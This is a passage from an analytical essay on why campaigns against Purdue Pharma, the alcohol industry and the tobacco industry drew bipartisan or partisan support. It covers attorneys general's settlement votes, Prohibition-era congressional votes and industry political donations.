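Some members also blamed a second culprit, usually one tied to the other party. Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, blamed a rule in the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health law, that tied part of hospitals' Medicare payments to patient satisfaction, including how well they managed pain. That law dates from 2010, so it can't explain how the epidemic began. Raskin blamed the Justice Department for its lenient settlements with Purdue in 2007 and 2020, both reached under Republican administrations. Both men still held Purdue responsible, but their explanations implied different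 reforms.

There is little sign that the agreement spread to other issues. Comer ended by saying he hoped for more such hearings in the next Congress. Twenty days later, a crowd broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Joe Biden's election.

### The 2019 offer and the attorneys general

In September 2019, shortly before Purdue filed for bankruptcy, the company and the Sackler family offered to settle the lawsuits against them. The family would give up Purdue and pay about $3 billion in cash, and a public trust would run the business and use its profits to pay the rest. The offer could have been worth up to $12 billion, although critics doubted that it would be worth nearly that much.

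State attorneys general had to accept or refuse. In mid-September, 25 states and the District of Columbia were against the offer, according to a survey in Associated Press' *States Split by Party on Accepting Purdue Pharma Settlement*. A month later, the Associated Press (2019) published a state-by-state list. By then 24 states had accepted and 24 had refused, while Kentucky and Oklahoma had already settled with Purdue separately. Adding the party of each state's attorney general to that list gives the following result:

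| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Republican attorneys general | 21 | 2 |
| Democratic attorneys general | 3 | 22 |

Five territories also accepted, and the District of Columbia refused. The two Republican refusals came from Idaho and New Hampshire, and the three Democratic acceptances came from Michigan, Mississippi and New Mexico. So 43 of the 48 states followed the party pattern, although almost nobody on either side spoke well of the company.

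Both sides had respectable reasons. Dave Yost, Ohio's Republican attorney general, said the deal would quickly put money into treatment. Democrats answered that it was too little and let the family keep most of its opioid fortune. The two sides may have been closer than the table suggests. Josh Stein of North Carolina, a Democrat who helped lead the negotiations, told the Associated Press that almost every state would have agreed if the Sacklers had guaranteed the full payment, but that the family refused. Iowa's Tom Miller, another Democrat, considered the decision a close call and warned against reading much into the split.

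But a close decision on the merits should not divide so neatly by party. Richard Ausness, who studies opioid litigation at the University of Kentucky, suggested in GBH's *Partisan divide grows over opioid settlement plan* (2019) that Democrats saw the case as a moral crusade and wanted punishment. He also suggested that Republicans had closer ties to the drug industry and were more reluctant to sue corporations. The political scientist Paul Nolette told the Associated Press that Democrats had suffered a backlash over earlier home foreclosure settlements and saw a political risk in not pushing for more.

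Purdue had also courted Republicans more than Democrats. From 2014 to 2018, it gave more than $680,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association's campaign operation and about $210,000 to its Democratic counterpart. The Sacklers had hired Luther Strange, a former Republican senator and attorney general of Alabama who had led the Republican association until 2017. According to GBH, Strange attended the association's meeting in West Virginia in the summer of 2019 and tried to persuade its members to accept the plan. He had also become a prominent conservative critic of opioid lawsuits, arguing publicly that they set a dangerous precedent for companies in general.

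This looks like a mild case of what the protection prediction describes. Strange gave Republicans a reason to settle that had nothing to do with whether Purdue was guilty. He did not ask anyone to defend OxyContin, and many Republicans may already have agreed with his reason. The donations don't prove much either, since Purdue gave to both parties and the larger sum is small by the standards of national politics.

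Mike Hunter, Oklahoma's Republican attorney general, won $270 million from Purdue in a separate settlement. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board accused him of "scapegoating" drug companies, and he barely survived a primary in which a conservative challenger attacked him for hiring outside lawyers to help with the opioid litigation. His narrow win counts against the idea that an alliance against a company holds because voters punish politicians who go easy on it.

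### The SACKLER Act

Congress had a chance to act on the shared anger. On 19 March 2021, Maloney and Mark DeSaulnier of California, both Democrats, introduced the SACKLER Act. It dealt with third-party releases, which protect people from lawsuits as part of someone else's bankruptcy. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, but wanted this immunity in return for contributing to Purdue's settlement. The bill would have stopped bankruptcy courts from blocking claims by states, tribes, local governments or the United States against people who had not filed for bankruptcy.

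More than 55 members of Congress cosponsored the bill. At a hearing that June, Healey testified in favor alongside Lawrence Wasden, the Republican attorney general of Idaho, whose state had refused the 2019 offer. Wasden said he hoped the bill would receive bipartisan support, which suggests that it did not yet have much. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' press release, *Bipartisan Attorneys General, Career Prosecutor, and Advocates Urge Congress* (2021), emphasized Wasden's party but did not name any Republican in Congress who backed the bill. The bill expired without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2023.

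Six months before the June hearing, Comer, the committee's senior Republican, had told the Sacklers that he disliked watching companies use bankruptcy to shield themselves. The bill addressed that complaint. One likely obstacle was that other companies facing mass lawsuits also used the release, so a member hostile to Purdue might still have wanted to keep it for them. The release also made it easier to reach the quick settlement that most Republican attorneys general wanted.

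### The Supreme Court and the final settlement

While the bill stalled, the courts took up the same question. In 2021 a bankruptcy judge approved a plan that gave the Sacklers immunity in exchange for about $4.5 billion. District Judge Colleen McMahon overturned it. Her ruling allowed nine attorneys general who had held out, all Democrats, to negotiate the payment up to $6 billion, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Statement on Appeals Court Decision*. An appeals court restored the plan in 2023. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog then took the case to the Supreme Court as *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*.

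The court rejected the plan on 27 June 2024 by five votes to four. Neil Gorsuch wrote the majority opinion, joined by three fellow conservatives, Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett, and one liberal, Ketanji Brown Jackson. Brett Kavanaugh wrote the dissent, joined by the conservative chief justice, John Roberts, and two liberals, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. The majority held that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel claims against people who are not bankrupt without the claimants' consent. The dissenters argued that cancelling such claims was often the only way to get victims paid, and that the ruling would be disastrous for victims.

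The justices were interpreting a statute and did not have to decide how wicked the Sacklers were, but they faced roughly the same trade-off as the attorneys general, between a certain payment now and the right to pursue the family. A person's politics evidently don't determine which side they take, because the justices' split crossed party lines even though the attorneys general had divided by party. The attorneys general, however, also had elections and party associations to consider.

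The ruling forced new negotiations, which ended in a settlement worth about $7.4 billion. The family is to pay at least $6.5 billion of that over 15 years. Those who want to keep the right to sue the Sacklers must accept a smaller payment or none. KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect* reports that attorneys general from all 55 eligible states and territories signed in June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reports that more than 99% of the creditors who voted supported the plan. The bankruptcy judge, Sean Lane, approved it in November 2025.

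The settlement was a shared remedy and the strongest evidence in this case for the coalition prediction, but it took almost six years. The Democrats who refused to settle in 2019 could say they had more than doubled the family's contribution, while the Republicans could say the money arrived after the worst years of the epidemic, when opioids were killing about 80,000 Americans a year. Signing a settlement is also easier than voting for a law, because every attorney general who signed brought money home and nobody had to accept a new rule for any company other than Purdue.

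The settlement took effect on 1 May 2026. Purdue no longer exists, and its business belongs to Knoa Pharma, a new company with a board appointed by the states and a mission to fight the opioid crisis. Three days earlier, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo had sentenced Purdue for the crimes it admitted in 2020, after hearing about five hours of statements from victims, many of whom begged her to reject the deal. Arleo told them that she had sent street dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, while those who started the epidemic would serve no time. When lawyers explained that the Sacklers needed 15 years to pay because they had to sell other businesses, she suggested that the family just preferred to pay later.

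Individuals have done less well than governments. The plan reserves $865 million for people who became addicted or lost relatives, with expected payments of roughly $8,000 to $16,000 each. But *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Reuters review that found about 40% of individual claims had failed by May. Pleus expected nothing because she could not find her son's 23-year-old medical records. At the end of October 2026, Richard Sackler was still fighting the sale of a mansion in Greenwich, Connecticut, that the family had pledged to the settlement. Lane refused to stop the sale and told Sackler's lawyer that his client no longer owned the house. Sackler plans to appeal.

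### From pills to fentanyl

By the time the settlement money arrived, the debate about opioids was largely no longer about Purdue. The main cause of opioid deaths had already shifted from prescription pills to heroin and then to fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid that traffickers make cheaply and sell illegally. *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* (Mulvihill, 2026) describes the fentanyl phase as the deadliest.

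Each phase has its own suppliers, so people could blame Purdue for starting the epidemic and someone else for continuing it. Carol Miller did this at the 2020 hearing, where she also said that three quarters of people who began using opioids in the 2000s had started with prescription drugs.

Six months later, at the hearing on the SACKLER Act, some Republicans on the committee talked about the southern border instead. Pleus told them that they were "distracting from your opportunity", and that countries with fewer overdose deaths do not have walls around them. This account comes from the committee's Democrats, who had a motive to make the Republicans look evasive, but it fits what Donald Trump's administration did in early 2025, when it designated several Mexican cartels as terrorist organizations and cited fentanyl as a reason for tariffs on China, Mexico and Canada.

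Blaming cartels and China was more than a diversion, because fentanyl was by then killing far more people than prescription pills, and suing the Sacklers would not have stopped fentanyl shipments. But the new culprits were also much more convenient for Republicans. Anger at cartels and China supports immigration and trade policies the party already wanted, whereas anger at a drug company supports lawsuits and regulation, which many conservatives dislike.

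Fentanyl traffickers, the new enemy, also prompted a bipartisan law, which Purdue never did. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which permanently places chemical relatives of fentanyl in the most tightly controlled class of drugs, passed the Senate by 84 votes to 16 in March 2025. Traffickers have no lobbyists in Washington and no lawful business that a senator might want to protect. Here too, the remedy was more divisive than the villain, and some Democrats opposed the bill because they expected it to send more drug users to prison.

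Purdue did not regain its reputation, and in that sense it remained a common enemy. Republican attorneys general signed the 2025 settlement even as their party was blaming China and the cartels. But the company was no longer at the center of the story of the opioid crisis. Without polls that asked voters in both parties the same question about blame over several years, it is harder to tell how far Republican voters followed their politicians.

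### Why Purdue was easy to oppose

Much of the unity against Purdue came from circumstances that campaigners did not create, the most important of which was probably where the victims lived. Comer represented rural Kentucky and Miller represented West Virginia, and both had constituents who had buried their children. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, thanked her colleagues for their outrage but said she wished there had been as much of it during the crack cocaine epidemic, which devastated Black urban neighborhoods. Bereaved families made the opioid deaths visible, but they could not have given Appalachian Republicans a personal reason to care if the deaths had all happened elsewhere.

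The public campaign also contributed little to the guilty pleas. The 2007 plea resulted from a four-year investigation by federal prosecutors and came a decade before Goldin's first museum protest. Politicians who attack a company usually risk being wrong about it, but with Purdue that risk was small after 2007 and smaller still after the company pleaded guilty again, three weeks before the hearing.

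Campaigners had more influence over the choice of villain. Purdue made only a fraction of the opioid pills that flooded the market, and other drugmakers, wholesalers and pharmacy chains have also paid to settle lawsuits. Purdue's share is about a seventh of all opioid settlements, which total more than $50 billion. Yet few Americans could name the wholesalers. Purdue was owned by one family, which had put its name on museum walls. Protesters, journalists and Healey, through her lawsuit, turned that into a story about the Sacklers in particular. This made it easier for conservatives to join in. Comer called the Sacklers bad actors and praised other drug companies for their innovation in the same speech.

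Purdue had a few defenders, though it is often said to have had none. Strange worked for the family, and the *Wall Street Journal* attacked the lawsuits. They argued about legal precedent and said little in praise of Purdue, perhaps because the guilty pleas and the museum protests had made open support embarrassing. A political party that defended Purdue also could not expect the years of donations that a growing industry might provide. The company was bankrupt from September 2019, and every version of the settlement required the Sacklers to give it up.

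The settlement also placed an unusually small burden on the public. It raised no taxes, took no product away from anyone who wanted it and sent money to every state that signed. Every eligible attorney general signed it. The SACKLER Act would not have cost voters anything directly either, but it would have changed the law for other companies and their owners, and Congress never passed it.

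## The alcohol industry, from the Anti-Saloon League to the present

A century before the Purdue settlement, campaigners against alcohol demanded that the country close an entire legal industry, and both parties voted for it. The Eighteenth Amendment is the most drastic bipartisan remedy that an American campaign against an industry has won. It banned making and selling intoxicating drinks from January 1920 and lasted less than fourteen years.

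### From the drinker to the saloon

For much of the nineteenth century, temperance campaigners treated drinking as a personal failing and asked drinkers to sign a pledge to stop. The Anti-Saloon League, which Howard Hyde Russell founded in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893, blamed the seller instead. By then brewers owned or financed many saloons, and a saloonkeeper who owed money to a brewer had a strong reason to keep customers drinking. The League portrayed the liquor trade as a villain that harmed drinkers as well as their wives and children.

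The Eighteenth Amendment closely matched this story. It banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcohol, but not drinking. People could keep whatever they had bought beforehand, and the Yale Club in New York stored enough to last until repeal.

### How a minority decided elections

The League's most effective organizer was Wayne Wheeler, whose career Daniel Okrent recounts in Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*. Wheeler joined the League in its first year, when the temperance movement had hundreds of thousands of supporters but little influence, partly because its organizations pursued too many causes. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union also campaigned for vegetarianism and public ownership of utilities, and the Prohibition Party had policies on forests and the post office. Each extra cause gave some opponents of alcohol a reason to stay away, so the League campaigned only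 against alcohol.

The Anti-Saloon League judged every candidate, regardless of party, only by whether he would vote "dry", meaning against alcohol. It supported dry candidates and worked to defeat "wet" ones, and its founder, Howard Hyde Russell, said it existed "for the purpose of administering political retribution". In Ohio it opposed 70 sitting legislators from both parties, nearly half of the legislature, and all of them lost.

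The League could do this without a majority because most elections involve many issues, and its followers voted on one. If a tenth of voters follow the League's instructions and back a candidate who has another 41% of the vote, that candidate beats an opponent with 49%. Wheeler told the journalist Lincoln Steffens that he worked as the party bosses did, "with minorities". For this reason the League preferred electing legislators to holding referendums, which it could win only with a majority.

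The Anti-Saloon League drew its voters from churches. Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, weakened a bill allowing towns to ban saloons before he signed it, and the League held more than 300 rallies against him in the 1905 election. Shortly before the vote, the League's Wayne Wheeler obtained a confidential letter in which the brewers' association asked its members to help Herrick quietly. He photographed it and sent thousands of copies to churches in time for the Sunday before the election. Herrick lost to a Democrat who favored temperance, while every other Republican on the statewide ticket won.

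In the game-theory model of a common enemy, an alliance holds if the penalty for deserting it is high enough. Nobody organized a penalty for going easy on Purdue, but the Anti-Saloon League made penalizing deserters the center of its work. Single-issue groups concerned with AI used similar tactics in the 2026 elections.

### An alliance of people who disliked each other

The League's allies had little in common except their opposition to alcohol. Evangelical preachers such as Billy Sunday thought drinking was sinful. Progressive reformers such as the social worker Jane Addams had seen what it did to poor families in the cities. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical labor union, believed that employers benefited when workers were drunk. Suffragists and the League's leaders both expected women to vote against alcohol, so each movement had a reason to help the other.

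The League also worked with rural populists in the West to ratify the amendment that allowed a federal income tax. Before 1913, liquor taxes had provided up to 40% of federal revenue, which gave even politicians who supported prohibition a reason to protect the trade. The income tax removed that reason, and within months the League announced that it would seek a constitutional ban on alcohol.

For some members of the alliance, however, the main enemy was other Americans rather than the industry. Many white Southerners supported Prohibition because they feared Black men who drank and voted. The Ku Klux Klan, which re-formed in 1915 and joined the cause later, hated the immigrants who drank in the cities. Campaigners could get these people and Addams to support the same law, but there is no sign that they came to like each other. Because the alliance was partly directed against other Americans,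 it is a poor model for reducing hostility between them.

Prohibition had supporters in both parties. When the House first voted on a Prohibition amendment, in December 1914, the Democratic and Republican leaders jointly led the opposition. A majority still voted for it, 197 to 190, but it needed two-thirds. The Senate passed a new version on 1 August 1917, and the House followed on 17 December. The percentages below are calculated from the votes by party in Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2025).

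| | For | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Democrats | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Senate Republicans | 29 | 8 | 78% |
| House Democrats | 140 | 64 | 69% |
| House Republicans | 138 | 62 | 69% |

Contemporary reports of the House vote on the Prohibition amendment differ slightly, but they show the parties dividing in much the same way. UPI (1917) counted 141 Democrats and 137 Republicans in favor. *Prohibition Amendment Submitted to States*, published in The Commoner, the newspaper of the populist Democrat William Jennings Bryan, described the parties as "dividing almost evenly".

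Some of those votes may have reflected caution more than conviction. By backing an amendment, party leaders could leave a question that divided their own voters to the state legislatures, and legislators who feared the League could vote for prohibition even if they continued to drink.

### The brewers as a wartime enemy

When the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, German-American families owned many of the largest breweries. John Strange, a prohibitionist politician from Wisconsin, said the country had German enemies at home as well as abroad, and that the worst of them were "Pabst, Schlitz, Blatz and Miller".

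In September 1918 A. Mitchell Palmer, the official in charge of seized enemy property, accused the brewers of paying for pro-German subversion. The Senate responded with an inquiry led by Lee Overman, a North Carolina Democrat. Wheeler had secretly helped start the inquiry. According to *From Temperance to Wheelerism*, he told a colleague that the League "could not have bought for $50,000" what it got from the investigation.

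The senators found that the brewers had secretly spent a great deal on politics. The Daily Beast's *The Great Beer Conspiracy to Overthrow the US* quotes the subcommittee's report, which called their campaign contributions "without precedent in the political history of the country". Brewers had demanded pledges from candidates in return for money, paid well-known authors to write articles supporting them, and helped finance the purchase of a newspaper, the Washington Times. Letters read at the hearings showed that their trade association kept lists of unfriendly businesses, including a Chicago hotel that had not joined a protest against Sunday closing.

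The evidence of disloyalty was much weaker. According to East Carolina University's account of the inquiry, the subcommittee did not directly charge the brewers with helping Germany's war effort. But they had funded the National German-American Alliance, a civic group that campaigned against Prohibition, and that was damaging enough in wartime. Under the protection prediction, an industry defends itself with donations and political allies. But in 1918 the brewers' donations became part of the case against them, and a politician who defended them risked looking like a friend of Germany.

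Ratification took 394 days, and Okrent gives the war much of the credit for that speed. The war weakened the brewers' resistance, but it probably explains less than he suggests, because the coalition against them already existed. In November 1916, five months before the country entered the war, voters elected the Congress that would pass the amendment, and Wheeler said the League knew on election night that it had won. By then 23 states had some form of dry law. Fourteen states had ratified before the Overman hearings opened, and many of the others could not act until their legislatures met in January 1919.

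### How Prohibition became a party issue

Through most of the 1920s, both parties contained opponents of Prohibition ("wets") and supporters ("drys"). The Democrats were more divided because their voters included dry Protestants in the rural South and wet Catholics in northern cities. In 1928 they nominated Al Smith, the governor of New York, who was Catholic and openly wet. The Republican candidate, Herbert Hoover, supported Prohibition.

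Wheeler had died the year before. The League now endorsed Hoover, and Time reported that this was the first time it had openly chosen between presidential candidates. Its superintendent explained that Prohibition had never before been an issue in a presidential campaign. The League planned to distribute its endorsement and a leaflet attacking Smith's record in some 30,000 churches. The endorsement followed the League's old rule of supporting whichever candidate was dry, but it also tied the League to one party's president, whom the Great Depression had made deeply unpopular within two years.

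The Democratic Party's leaders moved toward repealing Prohibition before many of its members did. Smith's choice for party chairman, the businessman John Raskob, was a major donor to the repeal campaign. Time reported that when senators later questioned Raskob about his donations, a Republican tried to use the testimony against the Democrats, while the Democrat who chaired the committee supported Prohibition.

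Opponents of Prohibition in Congress still worked across party lines in March 1932, when 145 of them signed a petition that forced a House vote on returning control of liquor to the states. Time's *National Affairs* called it the first clear vote on the issue since 1917. The proposal, made by a Pennsylvania Republican and a Maryland Democrat, lost by 227 votes to 187. That summer the parties gave voters different signals in their platforms. The Democrats demanded repeal, while the Republicans offered a complicated compromise that would let states choose but keep some federal control.

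Income tax revenue had collapsed, so the government needed liquor taxes again. Franklin Roosevelt, the Democratic candidate, promised that taxes on beer alone would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. After he won, the outgoing Congress approved the repeal amendment in February 1933. The two parties held almost equal numbers of seats, so the two-thirds majorities required many Republican votes. On 5 December 1933, Utah became the 36th state to ratify the amendment, which completed repeal. Although Prohibition had become a party issue, members of both parties voted to repeal it, as they had voted to adopt it.

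### Did the enemy or the remedy fail?

Events after repeal suggest that Americans rejected Prohibition more than they rejected the Anti-Saloon League's choice of enemy. They wanted to drink legally again, but few politicians defended the old saloon. In his proclamation of repeal, Roosevelt asked the states not to allow the saloon's return. Most states then adopted rules to separate brewers and distillers from bars and shops, usually by requiring them to sell through independent wholesalers. These rules addressed the League's original complaint, that brewers controlled saloons and used them to push drink. Left and right continued to blame the brewer-owned saloon for decades after Prohibition ended.

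Prohibition burdened the people it was meant to protect. Drinking fell at first, but anyone who wanted a drink had to break the law or use one of its exceptions, such as a doctor's prescription. New York's police commissioner once estimated that the city had 32,000 illegal drinking places. Criminals took over the trade, which no longer paid taxes, and the public came to see them as a new villain.

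Prohibition was also harsher than some supporters had expected. The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and the law that enforced it set the limit at half a percent alcohol, which made ordinary beer illegal. A ban on spirits and saloons that allowed beer and light wine might have lasted longer, though Congress had rejected attempts to exempt those drinks in 1917.

Campaigners who call a trade murderous find it hard to accept rules that let it continue. The League had helped defeat Herrick over changes to a bill that still let towns close saloons. Punishing politicians who compromised helped the League pass the Eighteenth Amendment, but it also made the amendment difficult to correct.

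### Labels, advertisements and donations since the 1980s

No later campaign against the alcohol industry has come close to the Anti-Saloon League's success. The most prominent alcohol campaign of the 1980s, against drunk driving, blamed drivers more than producers.

In 1988 Congress passed a law requiring health warnings on alcohol containers. Its best-known champions were Strom Thurmond, a Republican senator from South Carolina who had run for president as a segregationist in 1948, and John Conyers, a Democratic representative from Michigan and a founder of the Congressional Black Caucus. Since November 1989 every bottle and can has carried a warning that drinking during pregnancy risks birth defects, that alcohol impairs driving, and that it "may cause health problems".

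Left and right both supported this remedy, but their support is weak evidence of hostility to the industry. The label was part of a much larger bill against illegal drugs, so the final votes are a poor measure of how many members cared about it. The warnings cover what drinkers should avoid and contain no accusation against producers. The law also forbids states to require any other health statement on the container. This preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, spared producers having to print a different warning for each state.

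Warnings in advertisements would have cost the industry more. Thurmond, a Republican, and two Democrats, Al Gore and Joseph Kennedy II, sponsored bills in the early 1990s to require them. Brewers, advertisers and broadcasters objected, and broadcasters feared that beer companies would stop buying airtime. Thurmond testified for his bill in 1993, weeks after a drunk driver had killed his daughter. The opponents also had allies in both parties, and none of the bills became law.

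The industry kept those friends by donating to both parties. In 2016 its political action committees gave 44% of their money to Democrats and 56% to Republicans, according to Benzinga's *Politics' Push And Pull On The Alcohol Industry*. The industry also gave to both parties in some states. In Illinois, alcohol businesses gave $676,000 to the Democratic governor, Rod Blagojevich, between 2001 and 2007, and $200,000 and $178,000 to the Republican leaders of the two chambers, according to the National Institute on Money in State Politics.

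Individual parts of the industry have been less balanced. Boston University's *Beer Meets Politics* (2004) reported that beer wholesalers gave more than three-quarters of their contributions to Republicans that year, although their committee had not favored Republicans so heavily in 1990, when Democrats controlled Congress. In the 2020 presidential race, wholesalers gave 60% of their money to Donald Trump, while producers and retailers leaned toward Joe Biden. According to Wine Industry Advisor's *Report Shows $237 Million in Political Spending By American Alcohol Industry* (2021), wholesalers contributed more than $55 million to federal and state campaigns from 2017 to 2020, nearly twice as much as wineries, brewers, distillers and wine retailers combined. Many wholesalers owe their place in the market to the rules that states wrote to prevent the saloon's return.

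### The fight over drinking guidelines

In January 2025, President Biden's surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory that called alcohol a leading preventable cause of cancer. It linked drinking to at least seven types of cancer, with nearly 100,000 cases and about 20,000 deaths in the United States each year, according to the liver specialists' association AASLD. Murthy asked Congress to add a cancer warning to the label it mandated in 1988. Congress has not done so, and federal law bars states from requiring one on bottles.

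A dispute over the federal dietary guidelines had already begun. Since 1990 they had advised men to have no more than two drinks a day and women no more than one. Two studies were supposed to inform the next edition. Congress had directed the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advises the government, to produce one. Researchers working for a federal committee on underage drinking produced the other. The industry feared the second study because some of the researchers had helped write strict Canadian guidance on alcohol.

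Members of both parties came to the industry's aid. In October 2024, Mike Thompson, a Democrat from California, and Dan Newhouse, a Republican from Washington state, led 100 lawmakers in asking the government to suspend the second study. Both chaired the Congressional Wine Caucus and represented wine-growing districts, according to Roll Call's *New alcohol advice emerged from competing forces, Hill pushback* (2026). *The Dietary Guidelines Have Spoken*, Gremillion's critical account for the Consumer Federation of America, adds that about 25 Democrats had signed an earlier letter with James Comer. It also cites a Reuters report that the National Academies study originated with Tammy Baldwin, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin. Lobbyists for the brewer Molson Coors and for distillers had contacted lawmakers about her bill, but Baldwin's office defended the study as sound science.

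Comer, who had told the Sacklers that nothing excused their conduct, represents Kentucky, the home of bourbon. In January 2026, as chairman of the House Oversight Committee, he published a report that called the second study "irretrievably flawed" and said the administration had hidden documents about it from Congress. The report described all six members of the scientific panel as anti-alcohol advocates who had published research linking alcohol to poor health. Gremillion replied that their research only showed they were qualified to serve on the panel.

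The committee objected that a panel on underage drinking was an odd choice to study adults, and that the panel met with little public scrutiny. Those objections are more convincing than its charge of duplication. The report says Congress had "already" assigned the subject to the National Academies, but by the report's own dates, the administration authorized its study in April 2022 and Congress funded the National Academies study that December.

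The new guidelines, published the same month, set no daily limits. They advise Americans to "consume less alcohol for better overall health" and do not mention cancer. According to Gremillion, Reuters reported that health officials had earlier proposed lowering the daily limit for men to one drink and stating that alcohol causes cancer. NOTUS found that at least 15 alcohol companies and trade associations had lobbied on the guidelines in the third quarter of 2025. Two lobbyists told NOTUS they had argued that general advice suited the administration's "make America healthy again" program, with its emphasis on individual choice. The Distilled Spirits Council, which represents liquor producers, denied ever asking for the limits to be removed.

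The timing is consistent with industry influence but does not prove it, since the evidence left officials some room to choose. The National Academies had concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers die at lower rates than people who never drink, though women who drink moderately have a higher risk of breast cancer. The second study counted only deaths that researchers could attribute to alcohol. It found that risks rise with one drink a day and that no amount protects against death. *New study recommends 1 alcoholic drink per day* (Ungar and Swenson, 2026) reported that the researchers published the study independently in June 2026 and recommended a limit of one drink a day for everyone. Robert Vincent, the official who had led the work, said someone in the Trump administration had asked him to "kill the study". The health department denied sidelining it.

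### Why friends in both parties protect a producer

Left and right cooperated in this dispute, but to protect the industry, and producers did not have to choose a party to get that protection. Neither of the two predictions about corporate enemies describes this well. The dispute was still partly partisan. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, called the second study a "progressive scheme to ban all alcohol", as quoted in Consumer Choice Center's *Sen. Tom Cotton slams Biden-era HHS alcohol study*, but his villain was the Biden administration. Democrats could not as easily attack Republicans as servants of the alcohol industry, because Thompson and Baldwin were among its allies.

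The alcohol industry has kept allies in both parties for decades, which balance theory has trouble explaining. Under that theory, when two parties dislike each other but are both friendly with the same industry, the relationships are unbalanced and one of them should change. These alliances have probably lasted because they are mostly local and attract little attention. A California Democrat protects vineyards and a Kentucky Republican protects distilleries, and neither has to think of the other as an ally. An attack on the whole industry therefore threatens jobs in both parties' districts.

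Alcohol also lacks the kind of victims who made Purdue notorious. It directly caused 46,756 deaths in 2024, about 50% more than ten years earlier, according to KFF's *New Federal Guidelines for Alcohol Use* (2026). That is more than half as many as opioids caused annually in their worst years. But many of these people died slowly, after decades of drinking something their neighbors also drank, and their families may blame the drinker before the brewer. More than half of American adults still drink, and most of them do not think a company has harmed them.

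There is also no modern Anti-Saloon League to punish politicians for helping the industry. Think Global Health reported that alcohol companies had 303 federal lobbyists in 2023 and spent nearly $30 million on lobbying. Kristin Goss, a Duke University political scientist who studies social movements, told the publication that she doubted there was any meaningful campaign against alcohol.

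## The tobacco industry and its move toward the Republican Party

Cigarette makers once had supporters in both parties, as alcohol producers still do. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Studies Find Record Tobacco Industry Giving to Congress* (1996) reports that six of the ten members of Congress from tobacco states who took the most tobacco money from 1986 to 1995 were Democrats, but that nine of the top ten in 1995 alone were Republicans. Matthew Myers, the group's general counsel, said that tobacco had been a fairly nonpartisan issue until the industry chose "to make this a highly partisan issue" by favoring the Republicans.

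That is almost exactly how an industry under attack would behave if the protection prediction were correct. But Myers was campaigning against the industry, and other things besides the attack changed in those years.

### Where the money went

Tobacco companies gave money in federal politics in two main ways. Their political action committees (PACs) gave limited sums directly to candidates, and the companies and their executives gave the parties unlimited donations, known as "soft money", until a ban took effect in November 2002.

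The table gives the Republican share of the money the two parties received. The percentages come from dollar figures in Myers's 1996 release; Samuels, Douglas and colleagues' *Tobacco Money, Tobacco People, Tobacco Policies* (1992); the Los Angeles Times' *Record Shots of Corporate Cash Enrich Parties* (1996); and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign Contributions By Tobacco Interests* (2003) and *Tobacco Company Political Action Committee (PAC) Contributions to Federal Candidates*.

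| Election cycle | PAC money to candidates | Soft money to parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 | – | 92% |
| 1991–92 | – | 65% (to June 1992) |
| 1993–94 | 47% (1993 only) | – |
| 1995–96 | about 75% (1995 only) | 84% (to September 1996) |
| 1997–98 | 72% | 84% |
| 1999–2000 | 73% | 88% |
| 2001–02 | 77% | 80% |
| 2003–04 | 64% (to July 2003) | banned |
| 2005–06 | 76% | banned |
| 2007–08 | 66% | banned |
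| 2009–10 | 72% | banned |

The tobacco industry gave Republicans nearly all of its soft money in the 1988 election cycle, although the total was under $500,000. The companies then began to hedge, and by the middle of 1992 they had raised their soft money for Democrats from $38,000 to $731,000. By then the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, was giving Democrats slightly more than Republicans.

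After 1994 the tobacco companies largely stopped supporting both parties. In 1992, Philip Morris and RJR Nabisco, the two largest, had given Democrats at least half as much as they gave Republicans. By September 1996 they were giving Democrats a fifth as much, and the industry as a whole had already given Republicans twice as much as in the entire previous presidential cycle.

### An attack and an election in the same year

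In February 1994 David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), announced that the agency might regulate cigarettes. Its investigators were examining whether manufacturers manipulated nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. In April the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee led by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. Each said he did not believe nicotine was addictive. In May, Mississippi sued the industry to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers. The companies were also fighting President Clinton's plan to pay for health care partly with a cigarette tax. They accepted a smaller tax only in the second half of the year, according to internal documents analyzed in *Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations*.

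In November the Republicans won both houses of Congress. Waxman lost his chairmanship, and his inquiry ended. The Los Angeles Times article *GOP Wins Spell Brighter Days for Tobacco Firms* reported that responsibility for tobacco issues had passed to Thomas Bliley, a Virginia Republican who had received more tobacco money than anyone else in Congress. The following March, Philip Morris chairman Geoffrey Bible told shareholders that the new leadership offered "tremendous opportunities" and that donations to the company's PAC would help create a favorable political environment for years.

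Democrats and the courts continued to put pressure on the tobacco industry. In August 1995, Clinton and the FDA proposed limits on tobacco sales and marketing to minors. Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential candidate, opposed them. By September 1996, thirteen states were suing the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tobacco's '96 Lobbying Tab Is $15 Million*.

A company that gave more to Republicans in 1995 could have been seeking protection from Kessler or trying to win favor with the party that now controlled Congress. Companies that nobody was attacking also had reason to seek that favor.

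### What the timing can establish

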